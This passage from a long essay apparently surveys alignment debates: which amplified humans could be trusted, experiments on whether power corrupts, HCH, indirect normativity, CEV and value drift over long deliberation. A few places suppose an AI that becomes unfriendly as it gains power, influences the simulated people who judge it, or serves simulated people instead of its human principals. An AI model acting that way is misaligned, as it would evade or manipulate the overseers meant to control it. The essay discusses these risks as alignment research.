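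The two estimates differ by a factor of about 760,000. The world had about 7.6 billion people in 2018, so 1% is 76 million, compared with Zhu's hundred.

Zhu partly agreed. He was also pessimistic about the status quo, and thought that empowering the hundredth-best person would probably improve on it. The only advantage he saw in waiting was that metaphilosophy might advance, so whoever received the power later would start from a better position. He was much more worried about the thousandth person, who he thought would lead the world into catastrophe. If a religious leader were amplified, he put the chance that the whole world would stay religious forever at more than 50%. Zhu thought progress in metaphilosophy would be just as good if an empowered person made it, but he didn't trust someone without a strong grounding to make enough.

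Two other commenters gave reasons for caution that don't depend on Zhu's number. The first is that we can't choose a person with a good enough starting point unless we can already assess metaphilosophical competence. The second is that ordinary human progress, though slow and sometimes reversed, has a track record that progress by one empowered person lacks.

Part of the gap between 100 people and 76 million comes from the standards behind the estimates. Suppose the world has a 40% chance of avoiding catastrophe if nobody presses the button. A restrained person who mostly leaves things alone but prevents nuclear war might raise this to 45%. That person makes the world better off but fails Zhu's standard, because 45% is less than half. Zhu can therefore defend a very small number just by being pessimistic about the world, but a number defended that way is little evidence of whether amplifying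 a person makes matters worse. Christiano has the stronger argument on that question, though his 1% is also a guess, and it assumes that people who would hold back today would still want to after the button had changed them.

### Solitude, a short lecture and a control panel

Several replies depended on details that Zhu had left open. One commenter expected everyone in this position to go mad from solitude, so the number of safe people would be zero. The same commenter thought that perhaps 90% of adults would be good at achieving their goals if their psychological stability were guaranteed and they became more intelligent rather than just faster at thinking. Those goals might include a permanent authoritarian regime.

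Zhu considered such a regime a catastrophe. The commenter agreed that it would be one for humanity, but didn't think it would be one for the person who wanted it. Zhu replied that it could be a catastrophe for that person too, if they would have wanted something quite different after escaping every epistemic pit and thinking for a long time about what they value. He gave the example of a religious believer who relies on logic in everyday life and so, in Zhu's view, implicitly cares about having true beliefs. Zhu thought the believer's considered values would lead to atheism, but he didn't expect the believer to get there just by reflecting a lot. The commenter had a looser idea of what counts as considered values, so the two could predict the same future and still disagree about whether the ruler had succeeded.

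Another commenter thought it would matter whether the newly powerful person heard a five-minute lecture on lock-in, the danger that one set of values becomes permanent. It would also matter whether the most obvious option was to find out what they would think after more reflection and why other people hold their opinions, or to turn everything into their favourite thing. Zhu doubted that a lecture would help much, since people had already given five-minute lectures on the dangers of superintelligence. The comparison is weak, because a company may ignore such a lecture for fear of losing to a competitor, while a person who can overpower the world has no competitor to fear. Zhu's more serious doubt was that most people who chose to reflect would get stuck in mistaken views without noticing, because they would reflect using the same reasoning that had misled them before.

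### Bad values or bad reasoning?

The button also combines different reasons for distrusting a person. One commenter pointed out that we might fear someone because they are selfish or sociopathic, or because they make decisions badly. Amplification might well fix bad decision-making, but probably not bad values.

Zhu doubted that the two can be separated in people. A man who thinks the world is selfish may act selfishly, and others then treat him the same way, which seems to confirm his view. If he understood this loop, he might try being generous, find that people respond in kind, and stop being selfish. Zhu expected amplification to improve most people's reasoning substantially, but often not enough for them to notice such a loop, especially if they believe their values are fixed.

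The commenter accepted that this might be true of humans, but not that it is true of every agent. A paperclip maximiser can become a much better reasoner and still want only paperclips. Its beliefs could be perfectly accurate even if we describe it as being in a pit. This weakens Zhu's claim that the number of safe humans divides optimists from pessimists about AI, since people may disagree about the number only because they have different theories of human psychology. The commenter suggested dividing them more directly, by whether they think an AI can learn the relevant competence in training or think people must first understand it in depth and build it in.

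It can also be hard to tell a mistake from a different set of values. One commenter imagined an angry teenager who says he wants to kill everyone. If he wants this only because he believes the moon is made of green cheese, he is plainly mistaken, and someone can correct him by showing him a moon rock. The commenter could find no reliable test for cases that don't depend on a factual belief like this. Checking whether someone could talk him out of it isn't reliable, because a skilful persuader can talk some people into almost anything. Later regret isn't a reliable sign either, since a person who rewires himself to want only paperclips won't regret it. The commenter also imagined a person who removes the part of their brain that would make them power-hungry once they became powerful. It isn't obvious whether this protects their values or changes them.

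### How would anyone know they were in a pit?

A commenter asked Zhu how anyone could tell a deeply entrenched false belief from a true belief that nobody can dislodge, since the two look much alike from the inside. Zhu answered that sound metaphilosophical principles would help greatly. He thought humanity was already stuck in many entrenched errors it doesn't notice. His example was Buddhist enlightenment, which he believed carries real knowledge that nearly everyone in history has lacked. Someone who thinks it carries none might say that Zhu is the one who is mistaken. Zhu also thought that existing errors would do limited harm if people learned how to avoid entrenched errors in general and built this into an aligned AI, because the AI could help everyone correct them.

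The commenters tested the idea on slavery, which many societies long thought was right. One commenter said that an opponent of slavery who went back to 1600 would have seemed wrong to people there, and that even proof that later generations agreed would have looked to them like evidence of moral decline. Another objected that slavery was a moral error, not an epistemic one, because its supporters had different values. A third replied that people who learn to notice the fear in a slave's eyes are learning about the world, and that this would change how they behave.

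One participant traced the disagreement to whether a pit counts as epistemic when new information could free an ideal reasoner from it, or only when it could free a human. The person who had used slavery as an example accepted that factual and moral errors differ and instead offered a religious belief, such as that the Earth is 6,000 years old.

The age of the Earth is the easier case because anyone willing to look can find evidence against the belief. Whether a believer is in a pit depends more on how they treat that evidence than on what they believe. Slavery better supports Zhu's worry about concentrated power. Enslaved people knew something was wrong without a philosophical argument, but Western societies took a very long time and several wars to abandon slavery. A ruler whom nobody could resist could ignore the victims and win every war.

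This suggests a partial answer to how anyone inside would know. People can't always tell that a conviction is false, but they can ask what evidence or argument would change their mind and whether anyone can still present it to them. A ruler who has silenced every critic can notice that none are left without knowing which of them was right. This test won't expose an error that all the critics share, like the one nearly everyone shares in Zhu's example of enlightenment. But by this test, the restrained people in Christiano's reply look safer than those who try to work everything out alone.

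### Does power corrupt people or reveal them?

Christiano's estimate depends on people keeping their restraint after they gain power. Yudkowsky had given an evolutionary reason in 2008 to doubt that they would. Ancestors who used power to take more mates and favour their own children would have left more descendants. But few people would follow someone who announced such a plan, and humans are imperfect liars. Natural selection could therefore have favoured people who sincerely believe that the present rulers are corrupt and that they themselves would do better, but who enjoy power once they have it. Such people have no hidden plan to detect, so they could pass any interview for the button, even one with a perfect lie detector.

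Yudkowsky acknowledged an important difficulty, that hunter-gatherer bands tend to be egalitarian and to stop any man from rising far above the others. His readers raised others. Tyrants who fought their way to power may have wanted it unusually badly, while hereditary kings have often left ruling to officials. Animals also test limits when they are bored, so people might abuse power without any special instinct for it. Some rulers may also have had harmful ideals all along. Stalin, for example, may have believed before he had any power that communism justified sending opponents to labour camps.

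Yudkowsky thought the temptation could be resisted. He described feeling a rush of pleasure at the thought of publishing a one-sided story about a journalist who had treated him unfairly, then recognising the feeling and waiting for it to pass. He also cited George Washington, who refused a crown. But he thought people who resist the temptation should look for ways to avoid taking power rather than conclude that they can be trusted with it.

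Dai later asked why "power reveals" should be any less true than "power corrupts". Mao Zedong seems to have been a sincere idealist in his youth and went on to abuse power on an enormous scale. Dai found it hard to avoid concluding that altruism is a mask that people evolved to wear while it helps them and to drop once they have enough power. He had previously been less pessimistic, because he thought someone who owned a large share of a solar system could surely satisfy 99% of their selfish desires with less than 1% of the resources and leave the rest for altruism.

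A similar thought had appeared in a comment on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of a September 2021 conversation. Issawiki's *Human safety problem* quotes the comment, which describes human friendliness as "in large part instrumental" because it helps people cooperate with others of similar power, and often breaks down when someone becomes much more powerful. The commenter concluded that an AI that faithfully imitates typical human friendliness would become unfriendly as it gained power, even if nobody manipulated it and it never improved itself.

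One reply to Dai divided morality into empathy, an intuitive grasp of cooperation, a wish not to be a certain kind of person, and a habit of following one's culture's moral standards when doing so is beneficial to oneself. According to the reply, only the last stops mattering once someone is powerful enough. But empathy mostly extends to people nearby, and a few people have almost none. Matthew Barnett, whose earlier essay Dai had discussed, argued that people mostly cause harm as a by-product of pursuing something else or by failing to help. He also doubted that people become more altruistic as they get richer.

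It is hard to tell from history whether power corrupts people or reveals the character they already had, because their behavior once they rule may look the same either way. If power only reveals character, a good enough test might find someone who can be trusted with it, but if power changes people, even someone who passed a perfect test could become dangerous afterwards.

### Experiments with real money

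Experimenters can assign power at random, which separates its effects from those of the ambition that leads people to seek it. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) did this with students at a Swiss business school. They defined power as having both discretion over what to do and the means to impose one's will on others who cannot do the same, so a leader gains power by having more options or more followers.

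Their first experiment had 478 participants, 162 of whom became leaders and made one anonymous decision about how to divide money. A leader with one follower could keep the default split of 220 points to 190, or give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20. The leader could also take an extra 50 points at a cost of 60 to the follower. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points and cost the follower 180. Other leaders had three followers. Every selfish choice destroyed more than it gained, and the followers were sitting in the same room. These were the estimated chances that a leader would choose one of the selfish options:

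| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In the second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked all the participants what a responsible leader would do. Only about 3% chose the selfish option, and everyone learned the result. The 168 leaders then made five decisions in each of three stages. Seventy-two of them, chosen at random, received two extra followers in the second stage and an even more selfish option in the third. The other 96 kept the same number of followers and the same options throughout.

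Among leaders who had not called the selfish option responsible, 44 of the 94 with low power (47%) kept to their own standard by never choosing it in the last two stages, compared with 13 of the 67 with high power (19%). The estimated chance that a high-power leader would choose selfishly in all five decisions of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then 39%, while for low-power leaders it stayed between 13% and 15%. People who scored higher for honesty on a personality questionnaire behaved better at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Power had a larger effect on leaders with high testosterone.

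Bendahan and colleagues also describe the temptation mathematically. Let *x* be how far a leader goes in taking from the followers, *n* the most that the social norm allows, *L* the leader's starting money and *g* the gain from each further step. If *c* is the psychological cost of each step past the norm, the leader's benefit is

*L* + *gx* − *c* × max(*x* − *n*, 0).

The leader can take up to the norm, *n*, without psychological discomfort. Beyond *n*, taking more is worthwhile only if *g* is greater than *c*. The theory is that power reduces *c*. If *g* is 5 and *c* is 7, the leader stops at the norm, but if power lowers *c* to 4, the leader takes as much as possible.

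The experiments show convincingly that these leaders behaved worse when they had more power, but not that *c* fell. The fourth option tripled the gain from selfishness, which raised the reward for breaking the norm. Extra followers spread the harm more thinly. In the second experiment, when a leader gained 50 points, a single follower lost 60, but three followers lost only 20 each. A leader may have minded taking a little from several people less than taking a lot from one, without having changed. Real power often has the same features, so the results still help predict how people will behave, but they are weaker evidence that power damages character. Even without extra power, more than half the leaders broke their own standard at least once.

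*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) tried to separate these parts of power. Having more followers reduced leaders' principled moral reasoning, and having more discretion over payouts enabled them to act in their own interest. The first result is better evidence that power affects how people think, and not only what they can get away with.

Mead and colleagues (2018) tested whether narcissism explains how power corrupts. They told 206 people that they had achieved the best score for leadership, then told half of them that they would be the boss in a group task, with control over subordinates and rewards. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* reports the conclusion that power gives people a more inflated view of themselves. The possible role of testosterone again suggests that the effect varies from person to person.

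There is some evidence that behaviour in games for small sums carries over to real life, though such games may be a poor guide to how rulers behave. Armand and colleagues had real political leaders and citizens in northern Mozambique play a game in which citizens could send bribes. Citizens sent bribes to leaders whom the researchers had also observed taking community money, and these leaders were likely to reciprocate.

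### Recalled power and failed replications

*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) provides the best-known evidence that power brings out existing character. The researchers measured moral identity, roughly how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, they studied 173 working adults and 102 undergraduates. Some participants wrote about a time they had felt powerful, and others wrote about an ordinary day. The undergraduates then shared a pool of 500 points, from which each could take up to ten. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning a $100 lottery at the expense of the common good.

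Feeling powerful made people with a weak moral identity more selfish and less alert to moral issues, and had the opposite effect on people with a strong one. This fits the view in Sturm and Antonakis's *Interpersonal Power* (2015), a review of the field, that power frees people to express themselves, so their traits may determine whether the results are good or bad. Culture may matter too. Nautilus describes research in which feeling powerful made European Americans more selfish but Asian Americans less so.

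If these findings are right, whoever presses the button should look for someone with a strong moral identity. But the findings are hard to reconcile with Bendahan and colleagues' result that honesty gave no protection, although honesty and moral identity are different traits, and remembering a powerful moment differs from having power over the people in the room. Researchers have also doubted whether the effects of recalling power replicate. In response, Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) ran four experiments, reported in *Ease of retrieval moderates the effects of power*, and found that the effects became smaller, or even reversed, when people found it hard to remember a suitable episode. This might explain some failed replications, but it also means that the same method can produce opposite results.

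Related research has replicated poorly. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues reviewed 70 close replications of studies in which a subtle cue was supposed to change people's behaviour. In 94% of them the effect was smaller than in the original, and only 17% found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. A well-known finding that power makes people worse at taking another person's perspective also failed the one replication recorded in FORRT's replication database, under the entry *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*. Bendahan and colleagues had cited that finding as one reason why power might corrupt, so the failed replication removes part of their explanation but doesn't affect their own data.

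Experiments that use real incentives may be more reliable. FORRT's *The Lure of Authority* records a successful replication of an economics experiment on power and motivation, but one success with a different experiment doesn't show that the studies of corruption are reliable. Power also doesn't always make people behave worse. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* reports that people with less power tell more lies to promote themselves.

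The evidence suggests that people with more freedom to gain at others' expense do so more often, even when this violates standards they have just endorsed. Some people are more susceptible than others, but the experiments give no good way to predict who will be immune. They also involve far smaller increases in power than the button, and the effect of going from one follower to three is weak evidence about an increase of 10^15.

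### Does anyone inside HCH hold power?

HCH also amplifies one person, but its tree of copies does not put all the power in one mind. Most copies in the charity tree answer a small question and pass the answer up. Under Bendahan and colleagues' definition of power, a copy who chooses a value for *w* has discretion but can't enforce the choice, because the copy above can reject it. It also can't punish anyone or keep any of the money.

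Their formula also suggests that such a copy has little reason to be corrupt. If the copy gains nothing for itself from a dishonest answer, *g* is zero and it has no incentive to go past the norm, even if *c* is very low. A copy that spends an afternoon on the price of mosquito nets may not feel powerful either. The copy at the root has more power because it decides how to weigh the replies, and its answer may determine where the money goes.

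A copy may still want something other than money. A committed believer who receives the question about *w* can advance a cause by answering it in a certain way, so the gain is no longer zero. The copies meant to check that answer share the cause. Each has little influence, but together their habits determine what the tree concludes. A copy who understands this may realise that it is choosing for all of them and begin to feel powerful after all.

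Zhu's worry about epistemic pits applies to the tree even if nobody in it feels powerful. The economist will answer that *w* is zero without any temptation, because she believes it. In ordinary life she might meet someone who disagrees, but in HCH she consults only copies of herself.

Training an AI to imitate the tree adds another problem, which the 2021 comment identified. The human in the training sessions answers small questions with little at stake, so the records show how that person behaves without much power, but the finished AI may have a great deal. If it imitates the person perfectly, it will react to power as the person would, for better or worse. But if it has learned only from the records, its behaviour with great power will be extrapolated from cases in which the person had little.

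## Would simulated people keep sound values over a very long deliberation?

Nearly four years before his essay on HCH, Christiano described a design in which one simulated person thinks for as long as the problem requires. The main danger comes from the length of the deliberation rather than from power over others. Someone who reasons for centuries may come to hold values they would have found appalling at the start, and an AI would then act on those values.

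### A goal for someone else to work out

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to state a goal for an AI precisely without first settling what is good. Indirect normativity, a term he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means giving an AI a procedure for finding out what is valuable instead of a description of valuable things. *Indirect decision theory* puts the idea in one line:

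U(world) = how good I would judge that world to be after an idealised process of reflection.

The AI takes whichever action leads to the highest expected U.

Christiano wanted to make the "idealised process" exact, and he and his readers discussed how this would work in response to *Formalizing value extrapolation*, his 2012 summary of the proposal. The definition starts from recordings of one person's brain and a search for a mathematical model that explains them. It then gives this simulated person an idealised computer that can finish any calculation, however long. The person can use the computer to build a pleasant place to live, create companions and do centuries of research. The simulation finally produces a single number, which the AI tries to maximise. Since the simulated people can work out how the AI would behave and let the number depend on that, they can steer the AI in detail.

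Instead of running the simulation, the AI only has to make reasonable guesses about its result, as we do when we guess that the person would condemn torture. One commenter doubted that an AI could do even this. Suppose its builders give it only a scrambled version of the brain recordings, which nobody can unscramble except by trying every possibility. The definition still picks out the same person, because an idealised computer can try every possibility. We still know that this person opposes torture, but the AI has learned nothing it can use. Christiano had suggested that the AI could ask people, and the commenter replied that it would first need to understand humans well enough to know what to ask.

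*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* (2012) objects instead that Christiano formalised only how the work is handed over to simulated people and left every step of the work unspecified. This is accurate, but Christiano left the steps out deliberately. He thought that people facing a possible catastrophe should concentrate on surviving and leave philosophy "to someone on a more relaxed schedule". He claimed only that his proposal was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, and he did not consider it an adequate way to control AI.

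### Yudkowsky's version includes everyone

The best-known earlier proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which proposes that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says that Steve hurts people and somebody must stop him. An AI that can read Fred's mind finds that he is really acting out of hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the killing.

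Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far to trust such an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. As these grow, the AI should become more reluctant to do what the extrapolated people ask for, but should still listen when they warn against something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that we, extrapolated unimaginably far, would place enormous value on cheesecake for reasons we can't follow now. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should shut down or call a programmer.

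Christiano's proposal has no comparable safeguard, because it starts from one person, whose simulation produces one number whether the deliberation went well or badly. However, his version is exact enough for readers to say where it would fail, while Yudkowsky left the extrapolation itself as "something complicated" to be worked out later.

### Alone with an unlimited computer

A reader of Christiano's summary asked him to imagine being kidnapped and locked in a box for the rest of his life to answer an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure someone of cancer. After ten years he might be mentally ill, or so resentful that he gives the wrong answer out of spite. A simulated copy of him would feel the same. Removing the parts of the brain that produce boredom and resentment might change much else about the person, and entertainment might distract them or alter their values.

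Christiano replied that the simulated person would have unlimited computing power, and would probably start by creating a very pleasant environment and a community to work with. The companions could be copies of the person, simulations of other people, or people found by simulating whole worlds like Earth. Yudkowsky had also opposed extrapolating the person you would become by making every decision "alone in a padded cell". Our values depend partly on other people, and some of that influence makes us nicer.

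However, the first simulated person would have to create any companions. One commenter objected that it is far too much for one human being to design a productive society that resists value drift while also preventing drift in themselves. Another argued that no moral person would find companions by simulating Earths, because the simulations would contain all the suffering of real history. A founder who refused to run such simulations might have only copies of themselves for company, and the copies would share the founder's opinions.

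The same computer is a constant temptation. A commenter imagined someone who creates an attractive companion, gradually slips into a life of artificial pleasure, and never does the research. Even a careless mistake could be permanent, since the person might start a program that never ends. Christiano considered stopping any program that runs for more than, say, a million years, but he ultimately wanted the person to be able to run calculations of any length, so he could not offer complete protection.

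People's values would drift outside a simulation too. A participant in a later discussion expected real life to soon become so strange that a carefully built virtual environment might be a safer place to think. They thought the hardest part would be getting the environment's social life right, and that a small group of people might not be enough.

### Catchy ideas and the order of arguments

A simulated community solves the problem of solitude, but ideas can spread through it. *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI*, a memo from January 2024, describes a conflict between two aims of long reflection. People should explore value systems widely enough that most people consider a good one at some point, but they should also avoid traps, which are ideas that spread because they are catchy and that people then cannot give up. Wider exploration makes it more likely that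 someone finds a trap.

A false view that spreads slightly faster than the true one can overtake it if the deliberation lasts long enough. Suppose one simulated person in 1,000 holds a false but catchy view, the other 999 hold the true one, and the ratio of false believers to true believers grows by 5% a year. The two groups are equal in size when 1.05^*t* = 999, which takes about 142 years. This can happen without anyone arguing dishonestly or noticing anything unusual. The calculation assumes that the advantage stays constant, but it would shrink if evidence against the false view accumulated. Evidence would accumulate for questions such as the age of the Earth, but it may not for *w*, the weight of a future person's life in the charity case.

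Competition between communities might expose some bad ideas. Robin Hanson worries in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* that the world's cultures now change faster internally than they did centuries ago, while there are fewer of them and selection between them is weaker. A single simulated community would be an extreme case, with one culture and no rivals. But Hanson judges cultures by whether they are adaptive, and a culture can outlast its rivals without having better values.

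Chance could also affect which values a simulated person ends up with. A commenter told Christiano that his system might behave chaotically, because the person's first decisions about their environment would influence later ones. Designing a world to live in might change someone's character, much as an untested psychedelic drug could. The experiments on trolley problems showed that the order of two short cases can change philosophers' judgements. Over centuries of argument, a person would consider many cases, and each conclusion would affect which question they asked next.

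Under Yudkowsky's notion of spread, if Fred would become a different person depending on which book he reads first, the AI should leave the decision open until Fred has made it. A single deliberation is more dangerous because it produces a confident answer without any sign that the opposite order would have produced another. Still, sensitivity to order doesn't by itself show that the answer is bad. A critic in a separate discussion pointed out that going from "this value could easily have turned out otherwise" to "this value is not worth keeping" requires a value judgement. Parents, for example, might have loved a different child if chance had given them one, but knowing this doesn't make them love their actual child less.

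### Someone who knows they are simulated

Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, noticed that an idealised human might conclude that they are probably in a simulation, which could change their behaviour. Christiano had similarly conceded in 2012 that a person who finds an apparently infinitely powerful computer on their desk will soon realise that their situation is hypothetical. He said that if this happened to him, he would change his mind about how much people in hypothetical situations matter.

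One commenter feared that if simulated people care about each other as much as about people outside the simulation, an AI that follows their conclusions may neglect us, because simulated people could far outnumber us. But they might be right to care about each other this much. Someone who has discovered what it is like to be simulated knows something relevant that the rest of us don't, so the change in their values isn't clearly a corruption.

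Dai objected in the same period that the simulated people may be selfish. If selfishness is correct, or forms a large part of our actual values, they would eventually realise this and make the AI serve them rather than the biological humans who set up the arrangement. The problem arises because words such as "I" refer to whoever uses them. *Where do selfish values come from?* notes that we are not born with detailed descriptions of ourselves. Whatever makes a man look after himself must therefore identify him indirectly, perhaps as the person having these experiences. An exact copy of him would have the same values, but they would refer to the copy. The two men's interests could therefore diverge even if their values never changed. Dai thought that coherent extrapolated volition would have the same problem.

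How much this matters depends on how selfish the person is and on what the AI can offer a simulated person. A commenter described Christiano's scheme as a trade in which the AI makes our world a utopia and the simulated people give the AI a high number in return. Generous people would ask for that utopia, but selfish ones might ask for something else.

In the same discussion, a reader worried that the AI could influence the simulated people judging it, since they would be thinking about what it might do and might end up choosing a goal that is easy for it to satisfy. Another reader replied that they should not run a model of the AI until they understand how to do so safely. That is reasonable advice, but they would have to keep following it throughout the deliberation, even after they have changed.

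### Many short thoughts in place of a long one

HCH avoids some of these dangers because nobody in the tree thinks for long. Each copy starts fresh with the original person's values, works for perhaps an afternoon and stops, so it has no time to become resentful or build a private paradise. Christiano's preference for a few hours of work at a desk makes sense for this reason.

The content of the answers can drift as copies pass them up, even if no copy's values change and no copy reasons badly. Suppose a copy low in the charity tree reports that *w* is somewhere between 0.1 and 1, depending on whether it is good to bring happy people into existence. The copy above, who has nine other replies to read, writes "about 0.5". The copy at the root sees that 0.5 is above the threshold of 0.2 and chooses the pandemic charity, without learning that the original range included values on both sides of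 the threshold.

Small losses like this accumulate. Suppose each step preserves a sound conclusion with probability 0.99. The chance that it survives *n* steps is 0.99^*n*, which is about 50% for 69 steps, 37% for 100 and 0.7% for 500.

The charity tree has only three steps between a leaf and the root, so a conclusion from a leaf would reach the root intact about 97% of the time. The 0.7% figure applies to a tree hundreds of levels deep, or to a long argument in which each session builds on the last. It also holds only if every step is equally risky, errors are independent, and nobody repairs them.

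If each step has a 1% chance of losing a sound conclusion and a 5% chance of restoring one that was lost earlier, the proportion of sound conclusions settles at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01), or about 83%, however long the chain becomes. If the chance of repair is only 0.1%, the proportion falls to about 9%. The reliability of a long deliberation may therefore depend more on whether people recognise earlier mistakes than on how rarely they make new ones.

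The copies' errors are probably not independent, because the copies are the same person. In the extreme case, this person has a blind spot on 1% of questions and never errs on the others. Then 99% of sound conclusions survive any number of steps, far more than the 0.7% that survive if errors are independent. But no later copy can repair the remaining 1%, because every copy has the same blind spot. Independent errors can arise anywhere, but the next copy might catch them.

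### Is it drift or progress?

The calculation also assumes that some conclusion was sound to begin with and that changing it is a loss. Value drift here means change that a person's earlier selves would not endorse on reflection. The abolition of slavery greatly changed people's values, and most of us call that progress, but a method that prevented every change in values would have prevented it too.

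*Moral realism* suggests that reflection is moral progress when it leads us to answers along with arguments that would persuade us. This test usefully excludes changes caused by exhaustion, drugs or brain damage, but not those caused by a catchy idea, which also comes with arguments that people find persuasive. The test gives little guidance on what Yudkowsky calls long-distance volition, which a person's present self would find incomprehensible. Fred might need years of education to understand the argument, and that education might change what he finds persuasive.

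A participant in a later discussion of idealisation hoped that people could improve their conditions in small steps, with the people at each step choosing and approving the next one. The participant thought this would work well while the improvements are obvious, such as removing the risk of destructive conflict. After that it becomes less useful, because the remaining questions about which conditions are best are hard, and even the simple choices involve values. A long series of steps could also lead to an outcome that the people at the start would reject, since the people at each step approve only the next one.

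The difference between drift and progress depends on whether there is a moral truth independent of what anyone thinks. If there is, progress means getting closer to it and drift means moving away, whatever the people involved feel. Their approval is then only evidence of progress. Simulated people could approve of every change and still be wrong, or they could reach correct values that horrify us.

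If no such truth exists, the standard has to come from people themselves, but they can still be wrong about it. Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* argues that a person, Bob, can be mistaken about what his own morality prohibits because he has no direct access to its output. Progress for Bob would then mean working out what his values imply. But if hearing arguments in different orders would lead him to different conclusions, and he would endorse whichever one he reached, there may be no fact about which conclusion was progress. A simulated Bob would need to care about the order in which he heard the arguments, even though no order would lead him away from a truth.

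People also disagree about whether different people would reach the same values. *Convergence and compromise* examines whether, in reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand accurately what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it. If they would, it matters much less whom we simulate, and even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of going well. A writer in another discussion describes three possibilities. Each person's values may end up significantly different, reflective people may agree only because they share human peculiarities, or they may converge on something that some aliens would also accept. In the second case, people would agree without having found an independent moral truth, so agreement alone cannot settle whether one exists.

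Some values could survive a long deliberation without being good. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus worries most about malevolence and ideological fanaticism. A sadist who thinks carefully may only become clearer about what he enjoys, so in his case value drift would be welcome. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad raise the broader question of whether the evolutionary origins of some human values should make us distrust them. They consider this both if moral truth exists independently and if people in some way construct it. They note that sociopaths and sadists have human preferences too, and conclude that it is far from obvious that AI should be aligned with human preferences.

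### Should instinct be able to stop reflection?

In 2018, Dai described moral and philosophical reflection as one of the safety mechanisms built into humans. Slepnev thought instead that reflection is unsafe and tends to lead people in different directions, and that basic instincts keep it in check. His example was someone whose grand theory of society requires killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, but whose gut feeling is that killing so many people is wrong.

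Dai answered that instincts come from a very narrow range of experience, so we can't trust them outside it. Suppose you are playing a game on a very powerful computer and discover that creatures that seem sentient have accidentally evolved in it. May you shut the game down? The answer might depend on whether you save the game first, and whether you ever intend to resume it. If you can't save it, it might matter whether you could recreate the creatures exactly from a starting number. It might also matter whether identical creatures are already living in other copies of the game, either across the galaxy or on the same machine. You might also have a duty to prevent the creatures' suffering, or to make them happier than they would naturally be.

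Most people have no clear instinct about the starting number. Never shutting anything down isn't a safe choice either, because if the creatures don't matter, keeping the game running forever wastes resources that could do good elsewhere. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's rule of listening more carefully to "no" than to "yes", since either choice may destroy something valuable.

A commenter tried to answer with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who opposes the irreversible destruction of knowledge, perspectives and ideas. Under this principle, you may not shut the game down unless you save it first and there is a chance that somebody will resume it, but identical copies are expendable when resources are scarce. Dai replied with a thought experiment about two isolated computers, each containing one creature. The first creature can get a small reward by pressing a button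 that blows up the other computer. It never had access to the other's knowledge, so it loses nothing irreplaceable, and the principle seems to permit the killing. In a second version, the first creature can read the mind of the other, which is suffering terribly with no end in sight. Now the principle seems to forbid killing the other creature to end its suffering, because it is a unique source of knowledge. The commenter answered that the principle was never meant to cover every imaginable case.

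Dai's counterexamples work because most readers immediately feel that pain matters and that killing for a small reward is wrong. He was using instinct to test a theory, as Slepnev recommends, in a situation far outside ordinary life. But instinct alone would not have produced the questions or shown where the principle fails. Dai later suggested treating fast intuition and slow reasoning as safety checks on each other, which fits the exchange better than either original position.

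Reflection has the same origin as instinct, though. One writer distrusted our philosophical abilities because whatever produced them could test them only in normal situations. Another hoped that humans already have the minimal set of abilities they need to eventually solve any philosophical problem. Otherwise, this writer argued, it is hard to explain how people worked out that other universes probably exist, or made progress on how someone should make decisions when there are several copies of them. These successes are encouraging, but they concern what exists and how to reason about it. It is less clear that people can work out what is worth wanting as successfully.

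The designs differ in how well they preserve this check. A simulated person who lives for centuries in a world of their own making may lose the reactions that would once have stopped them. Copies in HCH keep these reactions because each copy starts fresh. But a copy who checks one figure in a plan may never learn that the plan involves killing anyone, and so may not react to it.

### Status, and whether errors correct themselves

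All of this assumes that people want to find out what they ought to value. In *Morality is Scary* (2021), Dai doubted that most people do. He feared that much of morality is a competition for status within a group, in which people win by displaying the right convictions. He has since added that admitting this usually lowers one's own status, so people have a reason to ignore it. In the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a questioner had asked the designer of another system about a similar problem. If someone's surroundings reward them for shielding their moral views from further reflection, an AI that respects their wishes may have to help them do so.

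One reply to Dai's worry was to gather 20 separate groups of philosophers, choose one at random later, and act on its conclusions only after 30 years. Each group would have a 5% chance of deciding anything, which might keep its members honest. This reduces the reward for seizing influence over the world, but not the reward for impressing the other people in the room, whose opinions matter most in a competition for status.

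In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Dai used this worry to challenge Christiano's argument for corrigibility, which holds that an AI that roughly understands its overseer's preferences will work to understand them better. Dai pointed out that the overseer may have a distorted version of their true preferences. They might give too much weight to a contemporary ideology, prefer advisers who agree with them, or try exotic experiences without enough caution. The human and the AI together would then converge on good values only if small distortions in human values also tend to correct themselves. If they do, a design that learns human values directly would benefit too, and corrigibility would lose much of its advantage.

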